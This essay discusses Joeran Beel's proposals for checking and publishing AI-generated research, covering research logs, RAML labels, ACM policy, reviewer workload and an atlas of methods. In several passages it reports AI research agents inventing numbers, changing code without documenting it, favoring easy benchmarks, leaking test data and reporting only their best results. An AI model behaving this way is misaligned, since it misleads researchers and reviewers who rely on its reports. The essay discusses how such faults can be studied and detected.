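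The strongest evidence on quality comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof goes well beyond the level of a good PhD student that Beel and colleagues had forecast, at least in mathematics. It also meets the demand for sound results, and no one has to judge whether it looks human.

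The proof checker Lean can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but recommender research has no equivalent. A program can run correctly and still compare two algorithms unfairly, so an agent can get reliable feedback on a proof but very little on the design of an experiment. This probably explains how AI could solve a famous mathematical problem in the same autumn that AutoRecLab produced bug-free code for meaningless analyses.

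Agents may also narrow the range of research. When the AI Scientist v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, choose from a list of benchmarks, they tend to favor those on which earlier methods already score well, or take the first few on the list. Both habits test a new method poorly, which counts against human-level quality even if the paper looks normal. If thousands of researchers used the same agents, they could all neglect the same difficult cases. In a June 2026 post, Beel acknowledges a related risk, that papers written with similar tools will become smoother and less original, but concludes that the benefits are greater. Recommender systems have long had a comparable problem with popular items crowding out the rest, which gives some reason to take the risk seriously.

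Beel's assessment of the systems has also become more specific. In the abstract of a later paper, on the Intelligent Systems Group's website, Beel accepts that AI scientists can plan and run experiments and produce findings supported by laboratory tests, patient data or formal verification. But Beel answers "No, not fully" to the question of whether they can defend their choice of method against alternatives they never considered. A PhD student has to answer such questions at a thesis defense, so by this standard the systems have not yet reached the level that Beel and colleagues forecast in 2025.

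## How does Beel want AI-generated research to be checked and published?

Beel wants named people to take responsibility for every paper, however much of it AI produced, and wants readers to be able to inspect how the results were obtained. In 2025, Beel and co-authors also wanted papers to mark which passages AI had written, but in June 2026 Beel, writing alone, argued that AI use needs no special disclosure, even in experiments. Beel still wants detailed records of the research process. There is some evidence that such records expose bad methods, but it is less clear who would have time to read them.

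### The 2025 proposals

After testing the AI Scientist, which invented numbers and missed its own errors, Beel and colleagues recommended that nobody publish papers written entirely by AI for now, and that the research community revisit this rule regularly as the systems improved. They also asked for a policy on AI-generated research from publishers such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind the SIGIR and RecSys conferences. They thought existing rules did not cover programs that carry out a whole study. ACM's earlier rules partly covered such programs. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* allowed authors to use AI tools only if the paper was "not primarily the result of the tool's generative capabilities", which would rule out most of what the AI Scientist writes.

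Of Beel and colleagues' proposals, the research log has lasted best. A program can record every step as it takes it, which people rarely manage. Beel and colleagues wanted the log to include the prompts, each change to the code and the runs that the agent abandoned. They also wanted authors to release a container, a package with the exact software they used, so that others could repeat the work. In the AI Scientist's e-fold experiment, readers could have seen from a log that the setting e stayed at 2 and that the program never re-ran the baseline. Beel and colleagues also suggested automated reports on why an agent chose or discarded a method. These deserve less trust than the rest of the log, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice.

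They proposed two standard formats for such records. The Research Process Markup Language (RPML) would store how an experiment was set up, including the settings and the versions of the code and data. The AI Scientist's coding assistant had often changed code without documenting it. The Research Attribution Markup Language (RAML) would cover the manuscript, with three labels for AI's part in it:

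- **Generated:** AI wrote the passage.
- **Edited:** AI wrote the passage, and a person reviewed and revised it.
- **Suggested:** AI suggested the content, and a person did most of the writing.

RAML would also store the model, its version and parameters, the prompts and the AI's drafts. The record below is an invented example, and its field names are not part of the proposal.

```json
{
  "section": "Related work",
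  "ai_involvement": "edited",
  "model": "GPT-4o",
  "version": "2024-05-13",
  "prompt": "prompts/related-work.txt",
  "ai_draft": "drafts/related-work-1.txt",
  "changes": "Author removed two invented references"
}
```

None of the labels fits text that a person writes and AI then polishes. This use is very common, and Beel and colleagues themselves acknowledge using ChatGPT for proofreading. The label "Edited" is also too broad, since it covers both a section where the author changed one word and one that the author almost entirely rewrote.

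Beel and colleagues wanted benchmarks, or standard tests, for the separate steps of research to show when AI reaches human quality. For example, experts would assess AI-written reviews, and benchmarks for experiments would check whether an agent had set up a method correctly. For research ideas, they suggested comparing the acceptance rates and citation counts of AI's and experts' proposals. Citations are an odd choice, given Beel's earlier work on how easily authors can manipulate them, and they take years to accumulate.

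They also proposed a competition at SIGIR in which reviewers would judge AI-generated and human papers without knowing which was which. They thought this could become practical within a few years. It would provide the blind comparison missing from their own test of the AI Scientist.

For students, Beel and colleagues recommended oral examinations, work in class, intermediate drafts and video explanations. Teachers can use these to check whether a student understands the work, which they can't determine from a log. Beel and colleagues also recommended AI-writing detectors to teachers, despite calling the tools unreliable in the same paper.

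In October 2025 Beel and colleagues called for trial tracks or workshops that would review papers written fully or partly by AI, "with transparent disclosure". This is more welcoming than the position eight months earlier, although a separate track could still keep such papers out of the main conference. The group compared the idea to a Turing test for recommender research. But a Turing test only works if the reviewers don't know which papers came from a machine, so the organizers would have to withhold the disclosure until the reviewers had decided.

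### From disclosure to accountability

The authorship policy that ACM (2023) adopted allowed authors to use AI to create content if they fully disclosed it. The policy exempted spelling checkers and similar tools, and ACM promised to update it as the line between these tools and generative AI blurred. Authors who had AI generate whole sections had to list those sections, the tools and versions, the prompts and their own later edits, which together cover nearly everything in the RAML record above.

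SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the new policy for authors in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. Under the policy, authors must describe in detail, in the methods section, any AI use in the research itself, including study design, coding, data analysis and figures, but they no longer have to disclose AI help with writing. All named authors are accountable for problematic content, whatever its source. ACM can reject the submission and impose further penalties, or retract the paper if the problem is found after publication.

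In *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, Beel welcomed the change and wanted to extend it to experiments, code and analysis. Beel argued that readers learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "we used ChatGPT to improve the writing". Authors may not know that they used AI, because code editors, spreadsheets and search engines often include it. In a lab like the planned AutoRecLab, AI would be used in every step, so disclosing it would be as uninformative as disclosing the use of software.

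Beel still wants authors to report anything that affects how others interpret or repeat a result, such as data that a model generated for the study. His practical disagreement with ACM is therefore fairly small, and mostly concerns routine code that AI wrote and the authors then tested, reviewed and archived.

Beel's complaint about vague statements is a better argument for detailed disclosure than for no disclosure. Beel asks whether ChatGPT removed typos or rewrote every sentence, and a good RAML record would show which. A reviewer who knows that AI wrote a section also knows where to look for invented references. Beel's point about built-in AI is stronger, because nobody could follow a rule that covers every tool with some AI in it. Disclosure could also backfire if reviewers mark down authors who admit using AI, since other authors would learn not to admit it.

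Beel has a stake in this debate and says so in the post. Beel will be a general co-chair of RecSys 2027, where ACM's policy applies, and has long campaigned for automating the field. The post ends by disclosing that AI wrote most of it from a comprehensive prompt and attached papers, and that the whole job took about an hour. Beel takes full responsibility for the content, which is a fair example of the accountability that Beel recommends.

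In the post, Beel still recommends RAML, alongside RPML, to make research open to inspection. But in 2025 Beel, Kan and Baumgart wanted journals and conferences to require RAML for every submission that involved AI. If it no longer matters who or what wrote a passage, there is little reason to label each one. The prompts, drafts and change history would still be useful, but they could go into the research log. The labels might still be used to assign credit, which was one of their purposes in the October 2025 call. Kan and Baumgart did not sign the 2026 post, so it isn't evidence that they changed their minds too.

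Medical publishing has kept more of the older approach. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network's medical journals still tell authors when and how to disclose AI use, prohibit some uses and hold authors responsible for accuracy.

### Restricting papers instead

Other venues have responded to AI writing by restricting submissions. According to Beel, the 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, required submissions to be substantially human-written and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without full peer review, now considers computer-science reviews and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere.

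Beel finds both reactions understandable. Such papers are especially easy to mass-produce with a language model, and somebody has to read them. But Beel objects that restrictions treat a symptom, are hard to enforce and reward people who hide their use of AI. This objection is strong against the NeurIPS rule, which depends on knowing how someone wrote a paper, but weak against arXiv's, which applies to human and AI writing alike, so nobody gains by hiding their use of AI. However, arXiv's rule also delays good papers and leaves the checking to peer reviewers who already have too much to do.

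Beel and his co-authors acknowledge that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of their October 2025 opinion paper calling for AutoRecLab, which they then edited and checked. The NeurIPS rule would probably have excluded the paper, and under arXiv's current practice it would probably have needed peer review first.

### Can authors answer for work they did not follow?

Accountability deters careless authors only if somebody finds the errors. In the 2025 test, an AI Scientist paper took about 3.5 hours of human work. If three reviewers each spent four hours on such a paper, they would spend 12 hours in total, more than three times as long as its authors. An author who submitted ten weak papers in the hope that one got through would take up 120 hours of reviewers' time, and would lose little if the usual penalty is rejection. Retraction is a harsher penalty, but it comes only after someone has discovered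 the problem.

SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference, can reject a paper without review for invented references, but it does not expect reviewers to check every reference. It also forbids reviewers to give submissions to language models or have AI write their reviews. Reviewers must therefore read papers without AI, even though authors can use it to produce them faster.

Beel accepts that there will be many more bad papers, and that reviewers will need either strong AI support or a different review system. The post cites some encouraging trials, including one at ICLR in 2025 in which an AI system gave optional feedback on 18,946 reviews. Of the reviewers, 26.6% revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators preferred the assisted version in 89% of the cases they assessed. This is good evidence that the feedback made reviews better written, but not that it helped reviewers find more errors.

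A trial at another machine-learning conference, ICML, is more relevant to accountability because it helped authors check their own papers. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers before submission. In a survey, authors reported that the feedback led them to run new experiments for 31% of experimental papers, and that 35.4% of theory papers had gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The figures depend on what authors chose to report, but they suggest that many are about to take responsibility for papers with errors they haven't noticed.

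Accountability gives authors a reason to look for mistakes, but they can still miss them. For example, the mistaken 8% figure in the abstract of Beel, Kan and Baumgart's preprint remained in the published abstract, although three people had signed the paper and ChatGPT had helped to proofread it.

Accountability becomes harder as research is automated. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that make thousands of decisions without human involvement and cannot themselves be held accountable. Beel concedes that authors who use a fully automatic system may not know every decision it made. Holding them responsible anyway could make them check their work, just as liability for defects they never saw makes manufacturers test their products. The comparison is reasonable, but errors in research are less likely to be noticed, because customers can tell when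 a product breaks and few readers re-run an experiment. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that researchers can verify only methods they understand, and should therefore choose their methods themselves. On that view, researchers cannot meaningfully vouch for an analysis they could not explain.

### What logs and code reveal

Records of the research process might help catch errors that authors and reviewers miss in the paper. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and colleagues investigated this in a 2025 study, which she presents in the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*. They tested the AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory for four faults: choosing favorable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures and reporting only the best of many results. They designed a separate experiment for each fault and randomized details such as the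 names and order of the options, so that they would not mistake an agent's preference for the first item on a list for a preference for easy tests. They found that the faults were much easier to detect with access to the logs and code than from the finished paper alone.

Selective reporting shows why. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes to an algorithm, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a real improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent writes up only that one, the paper looks like an ordinary success, and even an expert would find nothing wrong with it without seeing the other 19 attempts in the log.

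This is the best evidence for Beel's proposals, and it supports the logs much more than the labels. Readers would not learn about the 19 failures from a label saying that AI wrote the paragraph about the successful change. The evidence also suggests that journals should require logs and code at submission, when reviewers can still act on them.

Some developers now build such records into their systems. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes XCIENTIST, a research agent that records its design changes, comparisons and repair decisions, and lets users inspect failed stages as well as the final output. It can also narrow a conclusion when the evidence is weak. AutoRecLab also returns its code and logs, and Baumgart and colleagues leave it to researchers to inspect the code and interpret the results. A log of several hundred steps takes a person longer to read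 than a paper. Software could search the log for known faults, such as a baseline that never ran, but it would be worse at finding faults that nobody had thought to list.

A log also omits any experiment the agent never ran, so a study can be bad even if its log is accurate and complete. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents make it easy to produce plausible analyses supporting a claim, while the tests that would have refuted it are never run or never published.

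### An atlas of methods

Beel addresses this gap in the late-2026 paper on the Intelligent Systems Group's site about whether AI scientists can defend their methods. In the subtitle, he calls for "an Atlas of the Methodological Design Space". The design space is the range of choices open to someone planning a study.

That range is large even in a simple recommender experiment. Baumgart and colleagues note that the result can depend on how researchers filter the data and split it into training and test sets, which items the algorithm has to rank, and which random seed they use. Four choices with three options each allow 81 designs, and a typical paper might report one or two. If an agent tested only one design, even a faithful record of that choice would not show whether the other 80 would have reversed the result.

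Asking another AI for alternatives may not help much, because language models suggest a far narrower range of methods than researchers use in published papers, and different models tend to suggest the same ones. A catalogue compiled from the research literature could list methods that the models miss, and reviewers could use it to ask why the authors had not used a particular one. The catalogue would need constant updating. It would also reflect the field's habits, so if most papers made the same poor choice, that choice could easily look like the standard one. Somebody would still have to judge which alternatives matter for the research question and be able to explain that judgement to a reviewer.
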